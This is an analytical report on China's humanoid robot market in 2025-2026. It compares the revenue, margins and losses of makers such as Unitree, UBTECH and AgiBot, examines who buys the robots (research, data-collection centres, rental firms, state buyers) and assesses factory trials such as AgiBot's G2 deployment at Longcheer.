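Revenue per robot fell more clearly for UBTECH's full-size models. It dropped by about 24% in a year, from roughly 850,000 yuan to 641,000, as revenue rose 1,445.0% and units rose 1,946.7%. The earlier figure is based on only about 45 robots, and UBTECH has since added wheeled models for industry that are cheaper to build. Its accounts don't show how much of the drop came from the change in models and how much from discounts on the same model.

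The cheapest robots now cost much less, and UBTECH earns less from each full-size robot, but the best-known research model and the average production robot cost about the same as in 2025. Buyers planning a factory project probably won't see the 20.6% fall in IDC's average in their quotations.

### Unitree: more revenue, less profit

Unitree's revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.7 billion in 2025. Humanoids went from a sideline to its largest business over those three years, according to the prospectus.

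| Unitree's main product lines, millions of yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Four-legged robots | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Components | 27 | 45 | 104 |

Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, rose from 44% to 60% over the same period. The company recorded sales of 5,215 humanoids in 2025, at an average of about 166,000 yuan each. If humanoids earned the same margin as its other products, each one cost about 66,000 yuan ($9,200) to make. That would be far below outside estimates of the parts cost of a full-size humanoid, and would explain how Unitree can sell small ones for $16,000 at a profit.

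The Standard (2026) reports that revenue kept growing in the first half of 2026, rising 48.54% to 1.15 billion yuan. But profit excluding one-off gains and costs fell 19.34% to 244 million yuan.

Unitree's net profit went from a loss of 32 million yuan to a gain of 274 million, while its other measure of profit fell 19% to 244 million. The loss a year earlier came from a large non-cash accounting charge for employee shares. Yicai Global combined the two measures when it reported that net profit of 274 million yuan was down 19%.

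Unitree's third-quarter results, its first since listing, continued the pattern. The prospectus covers the first quarter, and subtraction gives the second.

| 2026 | Revenue, millions of yuan | Change on a year earlier | Profit before one-off items, millions of yuan | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 423 | +68% | 40 | −53% |
| April to June (calculated) | about 730 | +39% | about 204 | −6% |
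| July to September | 665 | +70% | 105 | −17% |

Unitree's results varied from quarter to quarter, partly because it paid for heavy promotion around the Spring Festival television gala in the first quarter. Revenue growth recovered to 70% in the third quarter, although sales were about 9% lower than in the second. Net profit was 113 million yuan, about half of the 224 million analysts had forecast, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

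#### Why the profit fell

Unitree attributes the fall mainly to research. In the first nine months, it spent 263 million yuan on research and development, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and 230 million on sales, just over three times as much (Global Times, *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth*, 2026). Together, these costs rose by about 327 million yuan.

Gross margin also fell, to 53.99% for the nine months, nearly six percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to an automated summary published by ITHome. At the old margin, Unitree would have kept about 105 million yuan more before tax. Profit before one-off items fell by about 81 million yuan, so without the drop in margin it would have been roughly level, even with the extra spending on research and sales.

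A lower margin can come from higher costs, price cuts or a shift toward cheaper models. Unitree's prospectus suggests higher costs, at least until May, because it reports steady selling prices but a sharp worldwide rise in memory chip prices. Businesses that rent out robots for events have been an important source of short-term demand. If that demand cools, the prospectus says, makers will compete for fewer buyers and may cut prices.

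### UBTECH: a smaller loss

UBTECH earned 590 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services in the first half of 2026 but lost 339 million yuan overall. Yicai Global reported that the loss widened by 23%, while Gasgoo reported that it narrowed by 23%.

Gasgoo is right. UBTECH's interim results give a loss of 338.8 million yuan, compared with 440.0 million a year earlier.

Excluding share-based pay, UBTECH's loss shrank by only 8%, from 368 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 339 million in the first half of 2026. The company recorded 72 million yuan of this non-cash expense in the first period and none in the second.

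UBTECH set aside 91 million yuan for customer payments it might not receive, up from 1 million, and attributes the increase mainly to a new way of estimating such losses. Its tax bill also rose from 5 million yuan to 59 million because some subsidiaries made larger profits. Without these two increases, the loss would have been a little under 200 million yuan.

UBTECH sells its robots for more than they cost to make, but it loses money because its operating costs exceed its gross profit. The company attributes the rise in its gross margin, from 35.0% to 44.7%, to the growing share of full-size humanoids, which earn more than its other products.

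| UBTECH, first half of 2026 | Millions of yuan |
|---|---|
| Gross profit | 567 |
| Research and development | 303 |
| Selling | 238 |
| Administration | 149 |
| Gross profit minus these three costs (calculated) | −124 |

UBTECH would need about 760 million yuan (60%) more revenue per half-year to eliminate its loss, if its gross margin stayed the same and its other costs did not rise. Those costs will probably rise. Yicai Global reports that the company expects to spend more than 700 million yuan on research in 2026, which implies at least 400 million in the second half.

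UBTECH's total revenue rose 104.2% to 1.27 billion yuan, but 139 million yuan of that came from Zhejiang Fenglong, a maker of garden machinery and hydraulic parts that UBTECH began to include in its accounts in April. Without Fenglong, revenue rose about 82%. Less than half of the total came from full-size humanoids, and the rest included sales of lawn mowers, pet feeders and cat litter boxes. The company's overall loss therefore cannot be attributed to humanoids alone.

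### AgiBot: high revenue, few details

AgiBot, which ships the most humanoids, publishes the least about its finances. *繼宇樹科技後 智元創新啟動上市* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that its chairman, Deng Taihua, gave revenue of about 300,000 yuan in 2023, 60 million in 2024 and 1.05 billion in 2025. In late October, co-founder Peng Zhihui said revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

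If so, AgiBot earned nearly twice as much in six months as in all of 2025. Dividing its total revenue by IDC's shipment counts gives about 202,000 yuan per humanoid in 2025 and up to 233,000 in early 2026. Using Counterpoint's higher count of 9,700 robots lowers the 2026 figure to 206,000. By either count, revenue per robot did not fall. AgiBot also sells four-legged robots and services, so these figures are upper limits on its average revenue per humanoid.

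AgiBot's claim is hard to reconcile with Frost & Sullivan's ranking, which put UBTECH first by humanoid revenue in the first half, with 620 million yuan, and AgiBot behind it. Both can be right only if less than a third of AgiBot's revenue came from humanoids. AgiBot would then have earned an average of less than about 72,000 yuan ($10,600) from each of the 8,600 robots in IDC's count. That seems low for a company that sells full-size and wheeled industrial models as well as small ones.

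The disagreement may also explain why IDC counts fewer robots than Frost & Sullivan but values them at $200 million more. AgiBot's claimed revenue exceeds the maximum consistent with Frost & Sullivan's ranking by about the same amount. If IDC credits AgiBot with most of what it claims, AgiBot alone could account for the whole difference. IDC has not published revenue by maker, so the match may be a coincidence.

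AgiBot's margins, and whether it makes a profit, remain unknown. Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* (2026) noted in August that the company had not released detailed financial results. A stock market listing would require it to publish full accounts. AgiBot began the listing process in Hong Kong in July, but 聯合新聞網's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* (2026) mentions reports in October that the plan was on hold.

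AgiBot's own forecast suggests slower growth in the second half of 2026. The company expected revenue of 4 billion yuan for the year, according to The Standard's *Chinese robot maker AgiBot starts Hong Kong IPO process, Securities Times reports* (2026). It earned nearly half of that by June, so it can reach the forecast by earning about the same in the second half. Its target for 2027 is 10 billion yuan, two and a half times the 2026 forecast.

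### Competition and margins

The makers that publish accounts still keep between 45% and 54% of revenue after direct costs. Their accounts do not yet show a price war, in which companies sell close to cost and gross margins collapse.

| First half of 2026 | Revenue, millions of yuan | Gross margin | Research as a share of revenue | Net profit or loss, millions of yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 1,152 | 54% (first nine months) | 12% (calculated) | +274 |
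| UBTECH | 1,269 | 44.7% | 23.9% | −339 |
| Dobot | 316 | 47.4% | 32.1% | −108 |

Dobot is a Shenzhen maker of robot arms that has moved into humanoids. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) shows revenue up 106.6% and a loss more than two and a half times as large as a year earlier, although gross margin improved slightly. Yicai Global puts Dobot's revenue from robots with embodied AI at only about 45 million yuan, so most of its business is still in other machines.

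Competition is mainly affecting spending on research. Unitree stayed profitable partly because it spent little on AI models while rivals spent heavily. It spent 8.5% of its revenue on research in 2025, and it acknowledged in its prospectus that it had not yet collected real-world training data or trained robots in factories on a large scale. By the third quarter of 2026, research spending had reached 19.1% of revenue, much closer to UBTECH's share.

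The higher spending will probably last. Unitree plans to spend 2.02 billion yuan from its listing on AI models, according to its prospectus, nearly 14 times its entire research budget for 2025. The company is paying for abilities that factories will need but that its current customers, mostly researchers and performers, can often do without. If those abilities arrive late, Unitree will have given up part of its profit without gaining the larger factory market.

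Unitree can also cut prices further than its rivals can. If it lowered every price by 20% and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would fall from 54% to about 42%, slightly below UBTECH's current 44.7%. The same cut would lower UBTECH's margin to about 31% and deepen its loss unless sales rose sharply. Smaller makers of research robots would be even more vulnerable to price cuts, because they compete directly with the G1 and spread their costs over fewer units.

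Access to funding will affect how long the loss-making companies can keep up. The Standard cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have slowed listings of humanoid makers while they examine whether high valuations and revenue from state-backed projects reflect real commercial demand. Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan before the slowdown. UBTECH was already listed, but its cash fell from 4.9 billion yuan to 2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of the Fenglong purchase. Companies still waiting to list may have to cut research or sell robots at lower prices to bring in cash, and price cuts would put pressure on competitors' prices.

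## Who buys the robots

Research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres accounted for 69% of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Their share was 83.8% in 2025 as a whole.

Research, performances and data collection accounted for about 17,250 robots in the first half of 2026, or 69% of nearly 25,000. That was a smaller share than in 2025, but more robots than the 15,100 or so in all of that year. All other uses together grew faster, from about 2,900 robots in all of 2025 to about 7,750 in six months. Most of the growth still came from research, performances and data collection, which accounted for about 9,700 more robots than in an average half-year of 2025, compared with about 6,300 more for all other uses (all figures are calculated).

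IDC compares a half-year with a full year, which may exaggerate the change. UBTECH expected to finish equipping a data-collection centre in Guangxi, in southern China, by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025). If other public centres also took delivery late in the year, public centres' share was higher for all of 2025 than for the first half. IDC has not published a breakdown for the first half of 2025.

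For the other 31%, ITHome lists factories, shops, transport and logistics, and leisure and tourism, along with the first sales to households, but gives no share for any of them.

### How four firms divide the market

Three other firms have published breakdowns for the first half of 2026, and at first sight they describe different markets.

| Firm | Use | Share of its total | Robots (calculated from share, except Frost & Sullivan's) |
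|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | research and education, performances, government data collection | 69% | about 17,250 |
| IDC | all other uses | 31% | about 7,750 |
| Counterpoint Research | performance, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,200 |
| Counterpoint Research | service and guidance | about 19% | about 4,200 |
| Counterpoint Research | manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |
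| Smart Analytics Global | "industrial and commercial" | over 70% | over 13,400 |
| Frost & Sullivan | production work | 3% (calculated) | 1,200 |

Counterpoint Research counts about 8,100 robots in service, manufacturing and warehousing, close to the 7,750 that IDC places outside research, performances and data collection. If both firms sort robots in the same way, almost all of the additional robots in IDC's count went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data-collection centres. The unnamed makers in IDC's count would then sell mainly to those buyers, not to households.

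Smart Analytics Global's 70% commercial share may not conflict with IDC's figures. TechRepublic presents it as a sign that robots are moving into factories and warehouses, but "commercial" can describe the customer instead of the task. A company that buys a dancing robot to rent out for shop openings is a commercial customer, although IDC would probably count the robot under performances.

Counterpoint attributes 37% of shipments to service, manufacturing and warehousing. To reach its 70% commercial share, Smart Analytics Global would also have to count another 33% of all shipments as commercial, which is more than half of the robots in Counterpoint's category for performance, data production and research. This is possible, because event businesses buy many robots and some companies collect their own data.

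Smart Analytics Global's description of Unitree's customers counts against this explanation, because it groups performances with research and education and contrasts them with AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers. If the firm doesn't count performances as "commercial", then fewer than 5,700 robots in its count went to research, education, performances and any remaining uses combined. IDC counts three times as many in research, performances and public data collection alone, and the two firms' totals are too close to explain the gap.

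Frost & Sullivan counts 1,200 robots in production work, fewer than the 2,900 Counterpoint counts in manufacturing. Securities Times reports that Frost & Sullivan associates production work with robots that operate on their own, efficiently, safely and for long periods. Frost & Sullivan also separates customer trials from paid deployment and routine operation. Counterpoint could therefore count a robot on trial in a car plant under manufacturing, while Frost & Sullivan counts it under data collection.

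The lower figure has some independent support. Zhu Kai, who manages a training centre, estimates that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the half-year, or fewer than 1,150, can do practical work on a production line, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*.

Counterpoint counts 4,200 robots in service and guidance, such as guides and shop robots. Frost & Sullivan has no obvious category for them, since it divides the market into entertainment, research and education, data collection, and production work. They can't all be in production work, because Frost & Sullivan counts only 1,200 robots there.

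### Data-collection centres

Local and regional governments pay for many of the data-collection centres. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reported in January that more than 40 state-funded centres had appeared in China within a year. The Standard reported at least 30 data-collection facilities by the end of 2025. The higher number may include centres that were still under construction.

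A 12,000-square-metre centre in Wuhan with imitation kitchens and bedrooms cost 200 million yuan ($29 million), according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes a centre in Beijing with 16 full-scale settings, including factory work, homes and care for older people.

UBTECH's contract for the Guangxi centre, in Liuzhou, was worth 126 million yuan. The centre had more than 100 humanoids when Reuters visited in April 2026. That is up to 1.26 million yuan per robot, about twice UBTECH's average revenue from a full-size humanoid in the first half of 2026. The contract also covered other equipment and installation, so the value of a public tender is a poor guide to how many robots it includes.

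#### How people record the data

The centres rely on teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. At Liuzhou, a trainer wears a headset that shows the robot's view and holds motion-sensing controllers. The robot copies the trainer's arm movements. Lao Dong's *China "nurtures" AI with data gold mine* describes a trainer at a centre in Zigong, Sichuan, making a UBTECH Walker S2 grab a package and use both hands to place it on the next table. Cameras record the scene while sensors in the joints record pressure and turning force.

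These recordings train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each recording pairs what the robot's cameras and sensors detected with the movement the trainer chose. After enough examples, the model can produce a movement when it receives similar images. Chatbot developers could collect much of their training text from the internet, but the internet has no comparable supply of joint movement records.

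Training is slow. A novice trainer at Liuzhou may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. Zhu says a robot needs thousands of data sets to learn even one basic skill. If each set is one usable movement, an experienced trainer would need about 50,000 attempts to produce 1,000 sets.

#### Whether the centres will keep buying

The Liuzhou centre is not unusually large, since Mugglehead reports that a centre in Hubei also uses about 100 humanoids. If 40 centres had 100 each, they would hold 4,000 robots, or about 9% of the 43,000 that IDC counted between January 2025 and June 2026. This rough estimate is based on two centres and leaves out sites that companies run for themselves.

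The sector has about 500,000 hours of good training data and needs 100 million, according to industry estimates that Poe Zhao, an analyst who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, cited in a Reuters report. No one has shown that 100 million hours would be enough. In April, IDC estimated that China had collected only tens of thousands of hours.

Robert Wu, head of the research firm Baiguan, argues that companies must overproduce robots for a time because only a large number of machines can collect the data. But Liuzhou seems to have had more robots than it could use. Reuters saw about a dozen trainers there with more than 100 humanoids, so most of the robots were not recording data under human control.

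At that staffing level, 40 centres would record at most about 960,000 hours a year (40 centres × 12 trainers × 2,000 working hours), so reaching 100 million hours would take about a century. If all 4,000 robots had a full-time trainer, it would take about 12 years, even if every hour were usable. Centres short of trainers would gain more from hiring people than from buying more robots.

Income also limits purchases. Liuzhou aims to sell its data to factories, but three employees told Reuters that it had no clear way to make a profit because running costs were high and data prices were low. Unless the price of data rises, further purchases there will depend on subsidies.

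The centres will still buy some robots after their first purchases. MERICS notes that datasets are hard to share because robots and their software follow few common standards. A centre that changes to a robot with different arms or cameras may therefore have to repeat many recordings. If 40 centres each replaced 100 robots every three years, they would buy about 1,300 a year, far fewer than they needed to open.

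New training sites could bring larger orders. The June 2026 programme to put 10,000 robots to work requires ten provinces to find at least 20 training sites each, Reuters reports. If all the robots went to the minimum of 200 sites, each would receive an average of 50. Private companies are also planning training centres. The robotics company Joyful Embodied wants to run a 24-hour centre of more than 3,000 square metres in Fujian, according to China Daily (2026).

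Other training methods may reduce the need for human trainers and their robots. Galbot relies more on simulated data, and some developers use videos of people. Such methods would give the existing centres less reason to replace their robots.

### Robots for hire

Companies rent dancing humanoids for promotional events. Kevin Li, chief marketing officer of the Chinese rental platform Sharebot, told Reuters that the daily rate fell from roughly $1,500 in 2025 to between $440 and $600 in 2026.

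Buying a robot to rent out could still be profitable. At $1,500 a day, a robot with the G1's list price of about $16,000 earned back its cost in 11 days of hire. At the new rates it needs 27 to 36 days, plus more to cover transport, repairs, operators and the platform's fee. The owner's main risk is that the robot spends most of the year in storage because too many others are available.

The available evidence suggests that supply has grown faster than demand for shows. Frost & Sullivan describes the performance market as broadly steady, and IDC reports that the share of shipments going to performances fell. Neither gives the number of robots shipped for performances, so it may still have risen.

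Rental also weakens the link between bookings and shipments. A rental business that hires out each robot five days a month can triple its bookings without buying another machine. If rental rates fall further, some owners may sell used robots, which would compete with new ones but not appear in shipment counts.

Counterpoint reports that Chinese rental businesses widely use AgiBot's X2, a small humanoid. AgiBot also rents out robots on demand and maintains them remotely, according to Zhang. In April, IDC reported that users' acceptance of robot rentals and subscriptions had doubled in a year, but it did not give the starting level.

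### From universities to schools

Research and education provided 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Another 17.39% came from "commercial consumption" and 9% from industry. Universities mainly use the robots to develop software and test ways of controlling movement, so a robot can be useful to them even if it can't do a job.

Shanghai University, for example, signed a contract to pay a local technology company 2.36 million yuan for a robot platform that includes a Unitree G1 EDU, a Galaxea R1 Pro and other equipment. The supplier had 60 days to deliver everything, and also had to install and test it. Universities that buy this way get machines from several makers through one intermediary, and may never deal with the makers directly.

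Demand is spreading beyond universities. IDC reports that vocational colleges, and primary and secondary schools that teach AI, have begun buying humanoids. A school may want a robot that pupils can program safely on a desk. It doesn't need one that can carry boxes, which opens the market to much cheaper models.

Leju sold 3,988 Aelos robots and 91 Robans in 2025, according to its prospectus, as reported in TMTPost's *Tencent-backed Leju Robot Files for an IPO in Shenzhen*. Both are small or medium-sized education models. Together they brought in 39.4 million yuan, or about 9,700 yuan ($1,340) per robot.

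IDC's count appears to leave most of these out. It includes only about 460 Leju robots of all kinds in the first half of 2026, but at the 2025 rate Leju would have sold about 2,000 Aelos robots alone in that time. The "education" in IDC's 69% therefore probably excludes many of the robots that pupils use. Adding them would raise education's share of units but barely change its share of revenue.

The school business also helps Leju sell larger robots. Its main education customers are universities, research institutes and education authorities, which it reaches partly through resellers. When Leju launched the full-size Kuavo in 2023, it could sell the robot through the same network. Several data-collection centres now use Kuavos, including the one in Beijing.

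### The first household sales

Household sales of small companion humanoids began only in the first half of 2026, according to ITHome. IDC has not published a figure for these sales.

Families were already buying humanoids, if the term includes small educational robots. UBTECH sold 15,202 of these, and consumers accounted for 88% of the revenue. If families bought the same share of the units, they bought about 13,400. IDC's count excludes these robots, so its new household market must consist of other models.

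Households still appear to have been a minor market for the robots Counterpoint counts. Its published shares leave at most about 3%, or 660 robots, for all the uses it doesn't name, including households. The household share could be higher if Counterpoint counts companion robots under entertainment or service.

Household sales could have a much larger effect on the second-half figures. UBTECH planned to start shipping its U1 household robot in September, according to Abdullahi's *Inside China's Push to Build a Shared 'Super Brain' for Humanoid Robots*, so none of the robot's 13,361 reported orders can be in the first-half count. If UBTECH delivered all of them by December and IDC counted them, they would equal more than half of IDC's first-half total.

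Robots that provide companionship are much easier to make than robots that do housework. Counterpoint says UBTECH's household brand, UWORLD, focuses on emotional companionship, education and entertainment. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose robots that do household tasks to reach a mass market within five years.

### How much of the money is public

Chinese national, provincial and local governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million in the same months of 2025 and $6 million in 2024. Reuters calculated these figures from nearly 1,000 completed tenders from state bodies.

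The $230 million in public tenders equals 31% of IDC's figure for worldwide humanoid robot revenue in the first half of 2026. If China's share of revenue matched its 77.9% share of shipments, the tenders equalled about 40% of the Chinese market.

These percentages could be too high, because the tenders include training systems and demonstration projects that IDC may leave out of its revenue. They could also be too low, because Reuters may have missed some tenders and its total excludes private purchases that governments subsidise. MERICS reports that some provinces and cities offer discounts to buyers of humanoids.

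Public spending through tenders rose 271% in a year, while IDC's figure for world revenue rose 322.7%, so tenders fell from about 35% of revenue to 31% (calculated). Public money was more important to the growth a year earlier, when tender spending rose tenfold. Reuters concludes that government purchases and subsidies, not market forces, have created the demand so far, but the tenders alone do not support so strong a claim.

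State-owned companies are also large buyers. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley found that orders in 2025 totalled more than 2 billion yuan and that state-owned companies placed many of them, for uses including power plants, data centres and entertainment. UBTECH's humanoid orders that year came to 1.4 billion yuan, so it alone may account for up to 70% of the total. State-owned companies may not be such large buyers from makers that sell mostly small robots.

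UBTECH depended heavily on state-owned customers. In the last quarter of 2025, it won contracts worth at least $123 million to supply them with humanoids and related technology. The contracts made up roughly 60% of its humanoid orders for 2025. Reuters notes that they also exceeded UBTECH's humanoid revenue for the whole year, but comparing them with orders is fairer. UBTECH and the Guangxi and Liuzhou governments did not comment to Reuters.

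Future state purchases could be much larger. In April 2026, the power company State Grid announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain and inspect its network. That is more than the worldwide humanoid revenue IDC reported for the half-year, although State Grid has not said how much will go to humanoids. State media reported that each robot would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. If that is right, State Grid would have a commercial reason to buy robots as well as a political one.

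#### Unitree's customers

Unitree's filings show a more varied set of buyers. Its five largest customers provided only 10.6% of revenue, and the largest, the online retailer JD.com, provided 3.5%, according to corematter's *The Involuted Biped*. No single government programme buying directly from Unitree could therefore account for much of its revenue.

Public money can still reach Unitree through many small purchases. Corematter notes that much of Unitree's Chinese research revenue comes from the budgets of state universities and institutes. This is harder to see when the purchase goes through an intermediary, as Shanghai University's did, because the robot maker's customer can be a private company even when the state pays.

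Research and education provided 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and foreign customers provided at least 40% of its total revenue. If the foreign share was the same for research and education robots, Chinese laboratories and schools accounted for up to roughly 44% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. Some of those buyers are private, so the publicly funded share was probably smaller.

Sales to universities may prove more lasting than sales to new data-collection centres. Universities have bought research equipment for decades and may continue even if industrial policy changes, whereas a city that builds a data-collection centre to attract robot companies may not build another. Counting both as state demand obscures how much of that demand is likely to last.

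#### Sales to related companies

A maker can raise its shipments by selling to a subsidiary, an investor or a joint venture. These buyers may need the robots, but they may also buy robots that an independent customer would refuse.

Unitree's exposure is small. Corematter reports that related companies provided less than 1.5% of its revenue, so these sales cannot explain its growth.

AgiBot has published nothing comparable. Counterpoint lists Sharebot among the business models AgiBot is promoting, but does not say who owns the robots on the platform or how many came from AgiBot. If AgiBot transferred a robot to a related rental business, it could count as shipped before anyone outside the group had paid to use it.

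Frost & Sullivan excludes sales within a group and to related parties when it calculates revenue, according to Securities Times. That could help explain the gap between AgiBot's place in the Frost & Sullivan ranking and the revenue AgiBot claims. Robot dogs, services and differences in method may also contribute to the gap. No published evidence shows that related companies bought a large share of AgiBot's robots.

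## How much work the robots do

Shipment counts can't show whether a robot does useful work after delivery. Six measurements would, but makers rarely publish more than one or two of them.

The best-documented trial of 2026 took place in June, when AgiBot broadcast its G2 robots at work for six days in a tablet factory in Nanchang, in southeastern China. The factory belongs to Longcheer, which makes devices for brands such as Xiaomi and Samsung. AGIBOT (2026) published the totals, and *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reported the working hours and some of the failures.

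| Measurement | What it records | Eight G2 robots at Longcheer, 23–28 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | tasks per hour, compared with a person doing the same job | about 127 per robot (calculated); no figure for a person |
| Success rate | share of tasks completed correctly | 99.99% |
| Time between failures | hours worked divided by number of failures | about 10 hours for the whole group (calculated) |
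| Human interventions | how often someone has to step in | at least one; no total |
| Teleoperation | share of working time under a person's remote control | no figure |
| Payback period | years until savings cover the robot's price | no figure |

AgiBot counted 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours, or one task every 28 seconds for each of the eight robots. If 0.01% of the tasks failed, there were six or seven failures. AgiBot may instead have based the failure rate on the 17,625 tablets that came off the line, in which case there were about two failures, or one every 32 hours.

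Without a figure for people on the same line, 127 tasks an hour can't show whether the robots are productive. The trial is much better evidence of reliability than of speed.

### AgiBot's G2 at Longcheer

The G2 has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. At Longcheer it takes a tablet from a conveyor, places it in a testing machine to within a millimetre, waits for the result and sorts the tablet as good or faulty. The first G2 reached the plant in December 2025, and by May eight of them covered the whole tablet inspection section, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026).

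Early in the livestream, one robot lost contact with a testing machine. Two tablets ended up stacked, and a worker had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Since December, engineers from AgiBot and Longcheer had fixed about 60 other problems, including sensor errors that made robots collide.

The Shanghai Municipal Government says the trial ran around the clock, but Zhang reports that the robots worked the factory's normal schedule, from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. Six such days come to 66 hours, close to AgiBot's own total of 64, which supports Zhang's account.

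AgiBot's earlier claims about the site are less consistent. In April, AGIBOT (2026) gave a success rate of over 99%, but the copy of the announcement on the website of the Australian news agency AAP gives over 99.9%. The robots handled about 3,000 tablets a shift, so the first figure allows up to about 30 failures per shift and the second up to about three.

The April announcement also gave a speed of up to 310 tablets an hour, and CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. At 18 to 20 seconds per operation, a single G2 can handle at most 200 tablets an hour, or 1,600 in eight hours, so more than one robot must have contributed to both figures, unless AgiBot counted parts of an operation as separate tasks. During the June trial, the line produced about 275 tablets an hour with eight robots.

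Success rates also leave out time when the robots are not attempting anything. AGIBOT (2026) reported in July that downtime losses were below 4% over 64 hours. The robots could have been stopped for up to two and a half hours in that time and still had a success rate of 99.99%.

AgiBot says it connected the robots to the line within 36 hours, but getting the first workstation into service took about four months. The 36 hours probably cover only the final installation. Yao Maoqing, the AgiBot partner, said later workstations took one to two weeks each. If so, most of the four months went into work that AgiBot doesn't have to repeat for the same task.

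The number of robots at work is still small compared with the order. *China's startup ramps up application of humanoid robots* (Ma, 2025) reported that Longcheer had agreed to take nearly 1,000 G2s. The eight robots in the June trial were less than 1% of that number. In April, AgiBot planned to have 100 in operation by the third quarter.

On 27 November, AgiBot announced that the G2 had started fitting speaker units at the Nanchang plant. Assembly requires more precise force control than loading a testing machine, and Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người AgiBot G2 "đứng dây chuyền" ráp loa* says the 99.99% figure applies only to the earlier inspection work. AgiBot also plans to put dozens of G2s on smartphone-testing lines at Lens Technology, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026), but that work is similar to what the robots already do.

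### Deployments at other sites

Other deployments have much thinner records, and most of the results come from the companies selling the robots.

| Site and robot | Number of robots | Task | Duration | Result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyson Electronics, AgiBot G2 | no figure | work on car-parts lines | no figure | no figure | none |
| SAIC-GM battery plant, AgiBot | no figure | precision work on a battery line | from March 2026 | positioning within 0.1 mm | press reports |
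| CATL, Galbot | no figure | tests on production lines | announced March 2026 | "successful", without numbers | Galbot |
| Pharmacies in over 24 Chinese cities, Galbot | no figure | picking medicines from shelves | continuing | about one minute per item; over 95% success | Galbot |
| Customers' factories, UBTECH Walker S2 | 500 factory robots delivered in 2025 | stacking boxes, quality control | no figure | 30% to 50% of a person's productivity | UBTECH |
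| Schaeffler, South Carolina, Agility Digit | no figure | handling bearing parts | over 65,000 hours at all customer sites | no success rate | trade press |

Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot has placed groups of G2s at Joyson and that Galbot announced a successful test at CATL, the battery maker. Counterpoint gives no measurements for either. The test could have been anything from an afternoon's demonstration to weeks of production, so the announcement is weak evidence of regular work.

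A Reuters investigation, also published by the Cypriot news site SigmaLive, describes a Galbot robot in a Beijing pharmacy that picks products from the shelves after receiving digital orders. At one item a minute and a 95% success rate, it would fail about three times an hour. Most failures happen because the robot can't grasp an item, so customers are more likely to wait than to receive the wrong medicine. Galbot told Reuters that it had not compared the robots' speed with people's.

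Agility's Digit has far more documented working time. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports more than 65,000 operating hours across Agility's customer sites. That is equivalent to about 32 robots working 2,000 hours each, or 127 times the combined hours of the eight G2s in the June livestream. These hours don't show how many parts the robots moved or how often people had to help. But 65,000 hours at paying customers' sites is better evidence of continuing use than a six-day trial, even though Agility ships far fewer robots than AgiBot.

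UBTECH's factory projects appear to be at an earlier stage. Geely's Zeekr brand tested UBTECH's humanoids in Ningbo by having them sort materials and move boxes and components. Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still handle all key tasks on the active assembly line. Airbus, which agreed to buy the Walker S2, called its project "a very early concept testing phase", according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

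In service work, makers tend to publish the number of robots and little else. AgiBot had more than 30 robots guiding visitors and giving information at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. The company did not report how many visitors the robots helped or how often staff had to take over.

Household work still needs a person alongside the robot. Fortune (2026) reports that a cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner with its robot, which can arrange shoes, fold clothes and change bin bags. One customer found the robot not very efficient and too large for a small home.

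### Are humanoids half as efficient as people?

MERICS quotes UBTECH's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans," but gives no reference for the quotation. Another MERICS publication, *UBTech*, dates the company's statement to January 2026 and applies it only to the Walker S2.

Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer (not its founder), said the Walker S2 robot is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. His statement appears to come from a Financial Times interview that The Irish Times republished on 29 January.

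The "half as efficient" figure is therefore the top of one company's range for one model. Tam had no obvious reason to understate the robot's performance, which makes his admission more credible than most manufacturers' figures. Still, UBTECH did not publish the test behind it or explain how it combined speed, breaks and faulty work, each of which could affect "productivity".

Later evidence doesn't show that the gap has closed. In April, an employee at the Liuzhou data-collection centre told Reuters that its robots could do simple tasks at only 20% of a person's speed or output. The employee thought they might catch up in two or three years. These robots were in training, so they may be slower than robots in a factory.

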